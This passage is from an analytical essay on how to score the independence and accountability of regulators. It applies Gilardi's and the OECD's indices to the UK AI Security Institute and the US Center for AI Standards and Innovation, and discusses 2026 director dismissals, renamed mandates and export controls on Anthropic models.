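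This is more useful than one overall score for diagnosing problems. The result is best read as a ranking of risk, because a regulator with poor safeguards may not have come under pressure yet. The main drawback for comparing AI bodies is that the tool counts powers and accountability as part of independence. Anyone testing whether independent regulators are less accountable would have to remove those parts first, or they would be partly comparing accountability with itself.

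### The agency that never disagrees

All of these methods have trouble detecting anticipated obedience, in which an agency works out what a minister wants and does it without being told. Suppose two AI safety institutes each plan 100 tests, ten of which are likely to embarrass the government. The first runs all ten and tries to publish the results, but the minister blocks publication of two. The second quietly drops all ten. A count of interventions would be two for the first institute and zero for the second, so the second would look more independent.

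Hanretty and Koop's definition of independence rules out both political interference and regard for politicians' preferences. Their data cannot detect such regard, so they cannot show whether a head who stays in office for 15 years is safe from ministers or has learned to please them.

Hanretty and Koop acknowledge the problem and offer a check. Only 26 heads in their sample had served for 12 years or more, and 18 of these worked at agencies with a vulnerability score of zero. They take this as a sign that the long-serving heads were not subservient. This doesn't follow, because a head who adapts to each new government would also survive every election and produce a score of zero.

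Their biographical evidence is better. The long-serving head of Sweden's environment agency successfully opposed a government plan to dam a river. The head of the UK's Office of Fair Trading served for 16 years, mostly under Conservative governments, and later sat in the House of Lords for Labour, which would be unlikely for someone who had simply done what Conservative ministers wanted. But a few biographies cannot rule out obedience among hundreds of agency heads, most of whom served much shorter terms.

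Hanretty and Koop's measure has a correlation of 0.67 with one that Maggetti used, the share of heads who left before completing two-thirds of their term. Despite this agreement, neither measure can identify a head who keeps the job by avoiding conflict, because both count departures. Maggetti's wider assessment could do better, since it also includes questions about outside influence on regulation. But staff who have spent years avoiding a subject may no longer attribute that to outside influence.

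The same thing can happen with companies, especially if an institute needs their permission to test a model. An institute that expects a company to refuse may never ask.

Better evidence would have to include the decisions an agency considered but did not make. For an AI body, researchers might compare the tests it planned with those it ran, and its draft findings with those it published. This would require access to internal records, but staff who knew outsiders would read these might leave awkward tests out of the plans too.

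In the Portuguese case, the regulator's apparent independence depends on which evidence is used. The head's departure raises the regulator's turnover but does not affect its vulnerability, because the government had not changed. Counting overruled decisions would make the regulator look weak, although it had proposed an increase that ministers were bound to dislike. If it had guessed what they would accept and proposed 6 percent, none of these measures would have recorded anything.

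## Whether higher scores go with better regulation

An agency can be free of political interference and still be bad at its job. Governments set up independent regulators because they expected better regulation, but Hanretty and Koop point out that this depends on the statute changing how the agency behaves, that behaviour improving its decisions, and those decisions affecting outcomes such as the price of electricity. The evidence that statutes change behaviour is modest. Most studies of performance leave out the agency's behaviour and compare its legal design with either the quality of its decisions or conditions in the market.

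### Star ratings for competition authorities

The best evidence on decisions comes from competition authorities, which investigate cartels, mergers and abuses of market power. In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, Koop and Hanretty compared authorities in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014. They wanted to know how well each authority investigates and how good its legal and economic analysis is. They decided against counting cases, because a large number of cartel cases might mean that an authority is good at catching cartels or that it has failed to deter them, and against using market outcomes, because these depend on much more than the authority.

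For this they used the one-to-five-star ratings that Global Competition Review, a trade publication, gives the authorities each year. The publication surveys people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists, and about one in seven of the experts it identified replied. Its staff combine the answers with their own interviews and with data on budgets, staffing and caseloads.

An authority that was average in every respect had a 20 percent chance of getting four stars or more. Raising its formal independence from the average to the top fifth increased the chance to just over 40 percent. The same increase in its formal accountability to politicians lowered the chance to 11.6 percent. These estimates control for the authority's powers, age and number of staff, the share of its staff who work on competition, EU membership, and the general effectiveness of the country's government.

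Greater powers improved ratings about as much as greater independence. Larger authorities and those in well-governed countries also got better ratings, while age and specialisation made no clear difference. Adding 100 staff had a smaller effect than increasing either legal powers or legal independence, although half of the observations were of authorities with fewer than 100 competition staff. Staffing no longer mattered when Koop and Hanretty measured it relative to the size of the economy.

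Part of the link between independence and the ratings may come from how the ratings are made. Global Competition Review gives credit for pursuing politically sensitive cases, including those against former state monopolies and against distortions that governments sponsor. An authority that takes on such cases is acting independently, so its star rating partly measures independence in practice.

The sample is also effectively smaller than its 315 yearly observations, because ratings barely change from one year to the next (the correlation between adjacent years is 0.958). If each country is counted once, using its latest rating, the correlation between stars and formal independence calculated from the published scores is about 0.26. With 30 countries, that could easily be chance. Germany's authority had five stars but one of the lowest independence scores, while Mexico's had three stars and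 the highest independence score.

The effect is clearer in the full model, probably because that model allows for lasting differences between countries and so gives more weight to countries that changed their laws. Few countries changed them substantially. In Greece, a reform raised the independence score from 0.08 to 1.25 and the rating rose from 2.5 stars to 3.5, though much else changed there during the debt crisis. In the Netherlands, the independence score rose from −0.10 to 0.38 but the rating fell from 4 stars to 3.5. The effect of independence remained in several checks, including a model in which each year's rating can depend on the previous year's. Formal independence probably helps, but the doubling is a very rough estimate.

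### Why reporting duties did not help

Koop and Hanretty expected accountability to improve an authority's work, because psychologists have found that people process information more carefully when they expect to justify their decisions. Accountability might also stop an independent agency from cutting corners, in which case independence would help most where accountability was high. The data did not confirm either idea. The negative effect of accountability is uncertain, because it was no longer significant in some of the checks.

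The kind of accountability the study measured may explain this. All 11 items concern duties to politicians, such as sending them plans, budgets and reports, or appearing before parliament. Such duties create paperwork, and an agency that has to explain itself to politicians may start to anticipate what they want. The result therefore provides little evidence about accountability to courts, professional peers or the public. But it suggests that requiring an AI safety institute to send its minister more routine reports is unlikely to improve the institute's tests.

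An earlier study that defined accountability more broadly, *Independence, accountability and perceived quality of regulators* (Hanretty, Larouche and Reindl, 2012), found instead that both independence and accountability went with higher perceived quality. It covered 16 regulators of telecoms, energy, rail and competition in five European countries, and measured perceived quality by asking academics, regulators and regulated companies to compare regulators in pairs. Its 24 accountability criteria included duties to the public, the courts, European authorities and other regulators. However, 16 cases are too few to separate the effects of independence and accountability from that of resources, which the study describes as an important confounding factor.

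### Investment and consumer prices

*The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Guidi, 2015) covers competition agencies in 27 EU countries from 1993 to 2009 and finds that their independence had no significant effect on foreign direct investment or consumer prices. This was true whether Guidi controlled for economic conditions, political institutions or both. In theory, independence should increase foreign investment because the government cannot shield national firms from competition law, and it should lower prices because companies are less willing to fix them if they expect strict enforcement. Guidi measured independence with an index of 34 indicators that runs from 0, for a country with no independent agency, to 1.

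The investment result is too imprecise to show that independence makes no difference. In the model with all the controls, going from no agency to a fully independent one raises investment by an estimated 0.060, with a standard error of 0.082. Investment here is roughly the ratio of foreign investment to GDP, so the estimated effect would have had to reach about 16 percent of GDP to be statistically significant, which is more than anyone expects from a competition law.

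The price test has a different problem because it uses annual inflation rates to test Guidi's hypothesis about the level of prices. Breaking up a cartel lowers its prices once, after which they may rise as fast as before, so a country with an excellent agency could have low prices and ordinary inflation. Guidi also notes that consumer prices result from billions of transactions, so violations in a few concentrated sectors may have too little weight to show up.

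The two studies of competition policy can therefore both be right. A lawyer can recognise a badly argued decision on reading it, but inflation also depends on wages, fuel costs and the central bank, so better decisions could earn an authority another star without visibly changing a national average. The studies also make different comparisons, since Guidi includes countries without an agency while Koop and Hanretty exclude authorities inside ministries.

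It is also possible that experts admire decisions that do consumers little good. The star ratings offer only a little reassurance about this, because they correlate at only about 0.4 with business executives' views of how effective competition policy is and how far a few firms dominate the market.

### Scrutiny and the price of electricity

Electricity prices depend more directly on a regulator's decisions, because most energy regulators set network tariffs. The Paris Dauphine researchers who found four dimensions in the OECD's data also studied changes in European electricity prices between 2013 and 2018. According to the OECD, prices fell more, on average, in countries where parliament, the courts and the public had gained more power to scrutinise the regulator.

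Brousseau and Gonzalez Regalado (2021) use four dimensions of regulatory governance in *Comparative analysis of regulatory governance regimes in the OECD*, which they label a "very first and incomplete draft". One dimension, "discretion", is high when the law specifies little about a regulator's obligations, so it looks like the reverse of the scrutiny that the OECD describes. Across 22 countries, more discretion went with higher electricity prices for industry, and growing discretion went with rising prices for households. An average increase in transparency went with a 4 percent fall in industrial prices.

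These are correlations, and the draft does not claim to show causes. European directives were pushing countries to change several parts of their energy regulation at once, so something other than scrutiny could have lowered prices. The state of an industry may also influence how a government designs its regulator. The draft tests many outcomes in four sectors, but its summary tables list only results significant at the 5 percent level. About one test in 20 would reach that level by chance. The results are also inconsistent, since broadband prices in telecoms tended to fall as discretion grew but rise as transparency grew.

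Low prices are not clearly a sign of good regulation. Politicians may hold prices down to please voters, which discourages the investment that independent regulators are meant to encourage. When the Portuguese government capped the increase in household electricity tariffs at 6 percent, consumers paid less than the regulator had proposed. If parliamentary scrutiny lowers prices, it may be protecting consumers or leaving the grid short of money.

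Evidence from other regions is mixed. A World Bank paper on 250 electricity companies in Latin America and the Caribbean finds that the governance of regulators affects performance. But allAfrica's *Nigeria Scores Well On Electricity Reform Rankings, but Power Supply Isn't Affordable* reports that Nigeria scored 0.897 on a regulatory governance index in 2024 while its electricity remained unaffordable and unreliable. One country cannot refute a general pattern, but Nigeria's case shows that a high score does not guarantee good service.

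The table shows where each study enters the chain. None of them measures separately whether the agency behaved independently.

| Study | Starting point | What it measures as the result | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koop and Hanretty | Statutes | Star ratings | Decisions |
| Hanretty and colleagues | Legislation | Experts' comparisons of regulators | Mostly decisions |
| Guidi | Legal design, from surveys and other sources | Foreign investment and inflation | Outcomes |
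| Brousseau and Gonzalez Regalado | Answers to OECD questionnaires | Prices, capacity and safety | Outcomes |

### What would count as success for an AI body

AI oversight has no agreed outcome measure. Indices of AI governance mostly count laws, strategies and institutions. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues that the best indicators of a regulation's success measure the problem the regulation was meant to solve. Proposed indicators for AI regulators include the speed of investigations, adequate staffing, incidents per hour of use, and harm weighted by severity. Speed and staffing describe the regulator's activity and resources. Incident rates are closer to an outcome measure, but they work best for common harms such as fraud, while AI safety institutes exist largely because of harms that are rare or have never happened.

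An institute that tests models can most obviously be judged by whether its evaluations are accurate, but only some of its findings are easy to check. If it reports that a model's safeguards are hard to break, outsiders may soon prove it wrong. But if it reports that a model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, nobody should test this by letting people try. Correct warnings can also look false afterwards, because a developer that fixes the problem prevents the predicted harm.

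A better test would use models with known faults. Researchers could train a dangerous behaviour into a model, hide it, and see whether the institute finds it. This would measure the institute's error rate, though only for the kinds of faults researchers had thought to plant.

Counting the dangerous releases a body has stopped is less useful. An institute without legal powers would score zero however good its tests were. A regulator with strong powers might also score zero because developers fixed their models before asking for approval, much as a competition authority may have few cases because it deters cartels. And when a regulator blocks a model, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm.

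The time between a finding and action on it is easy to measure, and delay matters when a model is already in use. But an institute that finds nothing has no delays, and one that reports only trivial faults could have a very short average delay. If an institute has no powers, its average would also depend on how quickly the company responded.

Severe harm would be the most relevant outcome, but it is too rare for this kind of statistical analysis. Suppose that a country with weak oversight has a 2 percent chance of a severe AI incident each year, and that good oversight halves this. Over ten years, ten countries with weak oversight would have two incidents on average, and ten with good oversight would have one. The countries with weak oversight would still have a 13 percent chance of having none. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level, researchers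 would need about 2,300 country-years of data on each type of oversight, which ten countries would take 230 years to supply.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats countries as separate cases. People in many countries use the same few models, so an incident in one country may result from a failure of oversight in another.

Researchers have more outcome data for transport regulators, because accidents happen every year. Brousseau and Gonzalez Regalado found fewer accidents at level crossings where rail regulators had become more transparent, and fewer operational incidents under more independent airport regulators. They also found slightly more derailments where rail regulators had gained independence. Each result comes from fewer than 20 countries, but researchers can repeat the analysis as new accidents occur.

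An AI oversight body could instead record near misses, such as a model getting around a safeguard during testing without hurting anyone. Railway researchers can check whether near misses predict accidents, but nobody can yet do this for catastrophic harm from AI. A more diligent body would also find more near misses and so might look worse.

Expert ratings may be the most practical option for now. Hanretty and colleagues found that academics, regulators and companies gave consistent judgements when they compared regulators in pairs, and that the results needed correcting only for regulators who promoted their own organisation. This method could also work for AI safety institutes. But many of the best-informed judges would be staff at the companies whose models the institutes test, and they may prefer a lenient institute to a good one.

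## Scoring the AI safety institutes

Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor its US counterpart has a founding statute, so anyone scoring them has to piece together the rules from ministerial statements, job adverts, official web pages and letters from legislators. Both score near the bottom of every independence scale. Their scores are too close to rank, although politicians treated the two bodies very differently in 2026.

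### Where the two bodies stand in law

The UK institute began with a ministerial decision and no legislation (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). Ministers have been slow to give it a statutory basis. When asked about statutory powers for the institute in July 2025, a technology minister argued that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In June 2026, a parliamentarian was still asking about a "promised AI Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*).

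The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up that department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* places it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses the prime minister's staff. The institute is therefore closer to the centre of political power than before.

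A chief research officer and a director lead the AI Security Institute as equals. The chief research officer is in charge of the science, and the director is in charge of policy, national security and operations. The institute's job advert, *Director AISI* (June 2026), describes the director's post as a Civil Service job that goes to the best candidate in an open competition. The director should stay at least three years, but this is "an expectation only" and binds neither side. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that the institute named Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and former government adviser, to the post in August.

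The institute has about 200 staff but cannot compel companies to do anything. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), a minister, said its role is to build an evidence base on AI risks to inform the government's decisions.

The US body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name and its tasks, which include evaluating models for national security risks, making voluntary agreements with developers and helping industry write voluntary standards.

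Congress gave the US centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts this at about an eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, which implies that the UK budget is roughly $80 million.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would give the US centre a statutory basis and $20 million a year. Under the text published by the House Science Committee (2026), the Commerce Secretary, acting through an under secretary, would appoint the director, who must have suitable experience. The subsection on the director sets no term and gives no protection from dismissal.

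Such protection might have mattered in 2026. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that the administration ousted the researcher Collin Burns four days after he became director in April. Khanna added that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, Burns's former employer. Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

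### The scores on Gilardi's index

The table applies the coding rules of Gilardi's index, which runs from 0 (least independent) to 1. All the scores are the author's own. Where the rules give no clear answer, the table shows the lowest and highest scores that a reasonable coder might give.

| Item | UK institute | UK score | US centre | US score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Head** | | | | |
| Term of office | three years expected, not binding | 0–0.20 | no fixed term | 0–0.20 |
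| Who appoints | the parent department, by open competition | 0–0.25 | the Commerce Department | 0 |
| Dismissal | no specific provision | 0–0.33 | no provision, so at the appointer's discretion | 0 |
| Other government office | no known ban | 0 | no known ban | 0 |
| Renewal | no fixed term to renew | 0–1 | no fixed term to renew | 0–1 |
| Independence a requirement for the post | in the job advert, not in law | 0–1 | no known requirement | 0 |
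| **Relations** | | | | |
| Law states independence | no law | 0 | no law | 0 |
| Obligations to the government | part of a ministry | 0 | part of a ministry | 0 |
| Obligations to parliament | no known duty of its own | 0–1 | no known duty of its own | 0–1 |
| Who can overturn its decisions | ministers can direct its work | 0 | the Commerce Secretary can direct its work | 0 |
| **Finance and organisation** | | | | |
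| Source of the budget | state money | 0 | state money | 0 |
| Control of the budget | the government, perhaps with the institute | 0–0.33 | the government, perhaps with the centre | 0–0.33 |
| Internal organisation | the director and ministers both shape it | 0.50 | the government, perhaps with the centre | 0–0.50 |
| Staff policy | Civil Service rules, perhaps with some freedom | 0–0.50 | the government, perhaps with the centre | 0–0.50 |
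| **Competence** | | | | |
| Who regulates the sector | the institute only advises | 0 | the centre only advises | 0 |

Neither body seems to have a management board of its own, although the UK institute has a chair and an advisory board. The calculation therefore leaves out the six board items and averages the other four groups:

- UK, lowest: (0 + 0 + 0.125 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.03
- UK, highest: (0.463 + 0.25 + 0.333 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.26
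- US, lowest: 0
- US, highest: (0.20 + 0.25 + 0.333 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.20

Counting the missing board as zero would lower each total by a fifth. Even the UK's highest score is half the average for Gilardi's separate agencies, which is about 0.52.

Several of these items have no answer that fits. Gilardi's scale for appointments, for example, ranges from appointment by a single minister to appointment by the agency's own board, but has no option for a panel of civil servants who choose on merit. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) explains that ministers had no part in recruiting the managing partner of Sovereign AI, another UK body, because the post was a Civil Service appointment. If the same was true of the institute's director, the choice was less political than the score indicates. But civil servants in a ministry work for ministers,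 so a score above 0.25 would be hard to defend.

Renewal is hard to score too. A director with no fixed term might score 1 because the appointment never needs renewal, or 0 because the director always depends on the department's goodwill.

Duties to parliament are just as hard to score, because the legislature deals with the minister instead of the institute. After the UK reorganisation, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the minister for AI, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), to ask for an update on AI safety. Khanna likewise sent his questions about the US centre to the Commerce Secretary. A literal coder would find that neither body has any reporting duty to the legislature and enter 1, the most independent score. Another coder would reason that each body is part of a ministry that answers fully to the legislature and enter 0.

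For the UK, the items on renewal, duties to parliament and the independence requirement account for almost two-thirds of the gap between the lowest and highest totals. The gap mostly reflects how a coder treats questions that don't apply.

### The scores on the OECD's tables

The OECD's 2013 tables run the other way, from 0 (best) to 6 (worst). These scores are also the author's own.

| Independence question | Position | UK | US |
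|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on strategy | the government gives it and sometimes publishes it, with no known duty to | 0–6 | 0–6 |
| Instructions on the work programme | as above | 3–6 | 3–6 |
| Instructions on individual cases | no known ban and no known duty to publish | 6 | 6 |
| Instructions on appeals | there are no appeals | 0–6 | 0–6 |
| Who can overturn decisions | the government | 6 | 6 |
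| Law states independence | no | 6 | 6 |
| Recruitment of staff | open competition in the UK, unclear in the US | 0 | 0–6 |
| Who appoints the head | one government body | 6 | 6 |
| Limits on leaders' previous jobs | none known | 6 | 6 |
| Other posts while in office | leaders of both have held two government posts at once | 3–6 | 3–6 |
| How leaders lose office | by decision of the government | 6 | 6 |
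| Jobs afterwards | depends on the general rules for officials | 0–6 | 0–6 |
| Length of term | none fixed, so the shortest answer is the closest | 6 | 6 |
| One source supplies over 70 percent of the budget | yes, the state | 6 | 6 |

The first six questions form the part on instructions, the next seven the part on staff, and the last the part on the budget. The totals, calculated as for the invented AI commission, are:

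- UK, best: (4.75 + 3.86 + 6) ÷ 3 = 4.9
- UK, worst: (6 + 5.14 + 6) ÷ 3 = 5.7
- US, best: (4.75 + 3.86 + 6) ÷ 3 = 4.9
- US, worst: (6 + 6 + 6) ÷ 3 = 6.0

The hypothetical AI commission, which also got all its funding from the state, scored 3.6. The real institutes score worse mainly because ministers can give them instructions and no law declares them independent.

The accountability table gives much less definite results.

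| Accountability question | Position | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly accountable to whom | the government | 6 | 6 |
| Duties defined or published | official pages describe them | 0 | 0 |
| Regulations need approval | neither body makes regulations | 0–6 | 0–6 |
| Who hears the final appeal | there are no binding decisions to appeal against | 0–6 | 0–6 |
| Regular activity report online | the UK institute publishes reports without a known duty; no regular US report | 0–6 | 6 |
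| Collects performance information | neither body lists what it collects | 0–6 | 0–6 |
| Puts that information online | some test results are online, but may not count | 0–6 | 0–6 |
| Running costs public | Congress sets a public limit in the US; the UK figure is a press estimate | 0–6 | 0 |
| Must publish decisions, consult, report and plan | each body does some of this without a known duty | 3–6 | 4.5–6 |

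The UK total could be anywhere from 1.0 (9 ÷ 9) to 5.3 (48 ÷ 9), and the US total from 1.8 (16.5 ÷ 9) to 4.7 (42 ÷ 9). The UK range is so wide that the institute could truthfully be presented as close to best practice or close to the worst.

Part of the uncertainty is about whether voluntary practice should count. The 2013 round scored only what the law required, so a strict coder would give no credit for the UK institute's research agenda or the US centre's public consultation on a draft evaluation guide. NIST announced on its website that the public could comment on the draft until February 2027. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge what information it collects.

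### A ministry unit on an agency's scale

Gilardi's own rule would give both institutes a zero because they are units of a ministry, while Hanretty and Koop would not score them at all. Scoring them item by item, as above, at least shows which protections they lack.

The zero on competence looks the most unfair, because a body that only advises gets it even if its advice is impartial. If parliament gave the UK institute sole power to license AI models but left it inside the Cabinet Office, with the same director on the same terms, its total score would rise from 0.03–0.26 to 0.28–0.51. Ministers would still have the same control over it, and they would have a much stronger reason to interfere.

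The institutes score badly mainly because almost nothing in law stops a minister from directing them, and the index is right about that. Their scores barely change without the items that failed Hanretty and Koop's test (appointments, competence and duties to the legislature). The UK institute then scores between 0.04 and 0.28, and the US centre between 0 and 0.19.

Governments can treat low-scoring institutes very differently. In the UK, under a Labour government, the institute held an open competition and appointed de Zoete, who had been special adviser to a Conservative education secretary and later digital director of the campaign to leave the EU (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). Under Ennser-Jedenastik's definition, this background counts as a tie to an opposition party. The appointment suggests that the government was not simply installing an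 ally, though de Zoete had been working for it as a part-time adviser since March.

In the US, the administration forced out a director within a week. Two former officials told the Associated Press that it later asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people welcomed this because it might bring the centre more influence and money. Critics feared that officials would soften its findings to please the technology industry. The centre still formally reports to NIST and the Commerce Department, so none of Gilardi's items would record the change.

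The House bill would give the centre a statutory basis, but its scores for appointment and dismissal would stay at 0 because the Commerce Secretary would still appoint the director and the bill would not restrict dismissal. An earlier draft from the House Science Committee (2026) provided for a study of whether the centre should become a separate agency of the department and what further authority it needed. A separate agency would be easier to score, but the Secretary could still dismiss its head if Congress kept the same appointment clause.

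### Depending on the companies under test

Both bodies can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, whereas telecoms and energy regulators can usually demand the access they need by law. Rost points out that companies can withdraw their cooperation from the UK institute at any time, and that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses access. The US centre also relies on voluntary agreements. In 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

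None of Gilardi's items covers who controls access to the product. Among the OECD's 2013 questions, only those in the scope-of-action table cover the power to demand information from companies, so an institute's independence score would be the same whether it could inspect any model it chose or needed the company's permission.

Companies have reasons to cooperate. The UK institute credits its tests with "concrete safety improvements", and a developer may prefer to hear about a dangerous flaw from a government tester than from an attacker. For the institute, working closely with developers is the only practical way to learn how their newest systems behave. But it risks damaging that relationship if it publishes an embarrassing result, which is the worry about impartiality that IAPS reported.

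Staff are another link to industry. An older job advert, the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, describes researchers and engineers "who would typically work at frontier AI labs". The AI Security Institute presents its leaders' backgrounds as a strength. Its technology chief, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chair was a leading technology investor.

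In its question about previous jobs, the OECD counts the absence of limits as a weakness. If the institute banned recent employees of AI companies from its leadership, its independence score would improve by 0.29 points, but it might lose the people best able to judge whether a test is good. The experts' next jobs may be a bigger problem than their previous ones, since a tester who hopes to return to industry has a reason not to make enemies there. General rules for officials may restrict such moves, but neither country's public documents contain a rule designed for AI evaluators.

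Links with industry can also expose an institute to political interference. If Burns lost the job for the reason Khanna says many people suspect, ties to a company made the director vulnerable because the administration was quarrelling with that company. It would be hard to capture this case in a single independence score, because the director was suspected of being too close to a company and also had no protection from the government.

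Funding is the only form of dependence on industry that the indices clearly measure, and they treat industry funding as a sign of independence. If AI companies paid half of the UK institute's costs, its OECD score, on which lower means more independent, would improve by two points, from 4.9–5.7 to 2.9–3.7. Its score on Gilardi's index would also improve, by 0.03. Yet the institute would then rely on the same companies for income as well as models and recruits.

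### New names and new mandates

In February 2025 the UK's technology secretary renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute without a vote, announcing the change in a written statement to Parliament. The minister said the new name better described the work the institute had always done, and that this work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Rost reads the change as narrowing the mandate to exclude bias, discrimination and wider harms to society.

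The change went beyond the name. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, the minister wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from. He had also launched a team inside it to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. These decisions show that a minister could set the institute's work programme and change its internal structure, and its scores on those items in the tables above reflect this. The priorities themselves may well have been sensible.

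A few months later, NIST (2025) announced that the Commerce Secretary, under President Trump's direction, would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and make it the industry's main point of contact in the government. The centre changed its name again in 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

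The centre's published tasks now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. These tasks fit badly with impartial testing. A finding that an American model was dangerous could help a foreign government justify rules the centre is supposed to resist. The centre also evaluates models from rival countries, and a foreign developer could reasonably question the neutrality of a tester that has to promote the developer's American competitors.

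This should count against the centre under the OECD's principle of role clarity, which requires that a regulator's objectives do not conflict. But the 2013 table has only one question on the subject, which is whether the law defines the regulator's duties or someone publishes them. NIST publishes the centre's duties, so the centre gets the best score.

Gilardi's index would not register the renamings either, because they did not change the scores for appointments, dismissal, money or competence. This would be less of a problem for a body whose mandate is set by statute, because a minister would need the legislature's consent to change the mandate. An index for safety institutes would need an item on who can rewrite the mandate, and both of these bodies would get the lowest score on it.

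### Licensing without a licensing law

In 2026 the US government gained considerable control over the release of AI models without giving its testing centre any new legal powers. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most advanced models before release. The government would have up to 30 days to review a model for security risks, according to *License to model* (2026) by the law firm HSF Kramer. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

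Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar anyone who was not a US national, including foreign employees of American companies, from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic then suspended access for everyone. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a limited group, and a few days later it lifted the remaining restrictions on both models (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

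Lawfare, a legal publication, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing in practice, although no single step does. It also says the president took control of releases in "near-total secrecy" and without explicit authority from Congress.

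The administration maintains that the review is voluntary. The controls applied to one company for less than three weeks, which is too little to show that every developer now needs permission. But Anthropic did need permission in June. When the Commerce Secretary eased the controls, he wrote to the company that "a license will no longer be required" for named partners, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain*. Other developers could see what might happen to a company that released a model against the government's wishes, so they had a stronger reason to volunteer for review.

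This makes the zero for competence misleading in another way. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a different part of the Commerce Department from the testing centre, had the power to block the models. If the centre's findings influence the bureau, they can keep a product off the market. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the public has never seen the criteria and that the whole process took place in private, so outsiders cannot tell how much influence the centre had.

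A coder could respond by treating the centre as sharing regulation with the government. That answer scores 0.25 on competence and would add 0.06 to the centre's total. The centre would then look more independent just as its work became more useful to politicians. It would be better to leave the independence score unchanged and record separately who acts on the centre's advice, under which legal power, and whether a company can challenge the result.

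The episode also showed that the UK institute depends on American companies for models and on the American government not to block access to them. A ban on non-US nationals would, on its face, cover British evaluators, and according to Chatham House, the restrictions reached cyber defenders from partner countries. Neither index accounts for interference by a foreign government.

### Two existing ratings of AI governance

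Two existing ratings do not examine legal provisions in detail. One of them, the AGILE Index, compares countries' governance of AI and records whether each country has an AI safety institute. This is easy to check and does not penalise institutes that have no statute, but it does not measure whether an institute has a director, a budget or access to any models. On this indicator alone, the US would have scored the same in April 2026, when its centre lost a director after four days, as in a year when no director left.

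Rost asks harder questions. His paper rates six arrangements for governing AI on six dimensions from political theory, using four grades: strong, adequate, strained and failing. The dimensions come from work on the extreme case of a superintelligent AI, which the companion paper *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* discusses. For the UK institute, the results are:

| Dimension | What it requires | Grade |
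|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | public reasons that the people affected could accept | strained |
| Accountability | information, debate and consequences, as Bovens defines them | adequate |
| Corrigibility | outside power to correct or stop an AI system | failing |
| Non-domination | people affected can contest decisions | strained |
| Subsidiarity | authority at the lowest level that works | adequate |
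| Institutional resilience | no single point of failure | strained |

The institute gets the "failing" grade, like Gilardi's zero for competence, because it cannot force a developer to disclose anything, change a model or delay a release. Rost usefully reports this separately, so it does not lower a score for independence. He also gives weight to facts that the older indices miss, such as the institute's reliance on voluntary access and its change of mandate in 2025.

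The "adequate" grade for accountability is based mainly on the institute's openness. Rost cites its published evaluations, its report on trends in advanced AI, its free testing software and scrutiny by a parliamentary committee. He weighs these against the UK's lack of an effective system for reporting AI incidents and the absence of any duty to disclose that a company has refused access.

"Adequate" seems too generous by the paper's own standards. An arrangement is "adequate" if its gaps are minor, and "strained" if it has weaknesses that existing mechanisms cannot fix without reform. A company's secret refusal to provide a model is more than a minor gap in a system built on voluntary testing, and fixing it would probably take a new rule. Rost's question also requires an independent forum and "demonstrated enforcement". A parliamentary committee is a forum, but the paper gives no example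 of the institute facing a consequence for poor work.

The grade also combines two kinds of accountability, because published test results help people judge the AI companies while a committee hearing helps them judge the institute. Parliament could question the institute thoroughly without the companies having to explain anything. The US medicines regulator gets a "strong" grade on the same dimension partly because it can recall manufacturers' products. That power shows that the manufacturers are accountable to the regulator, but not that anyone holds the regulator to account.

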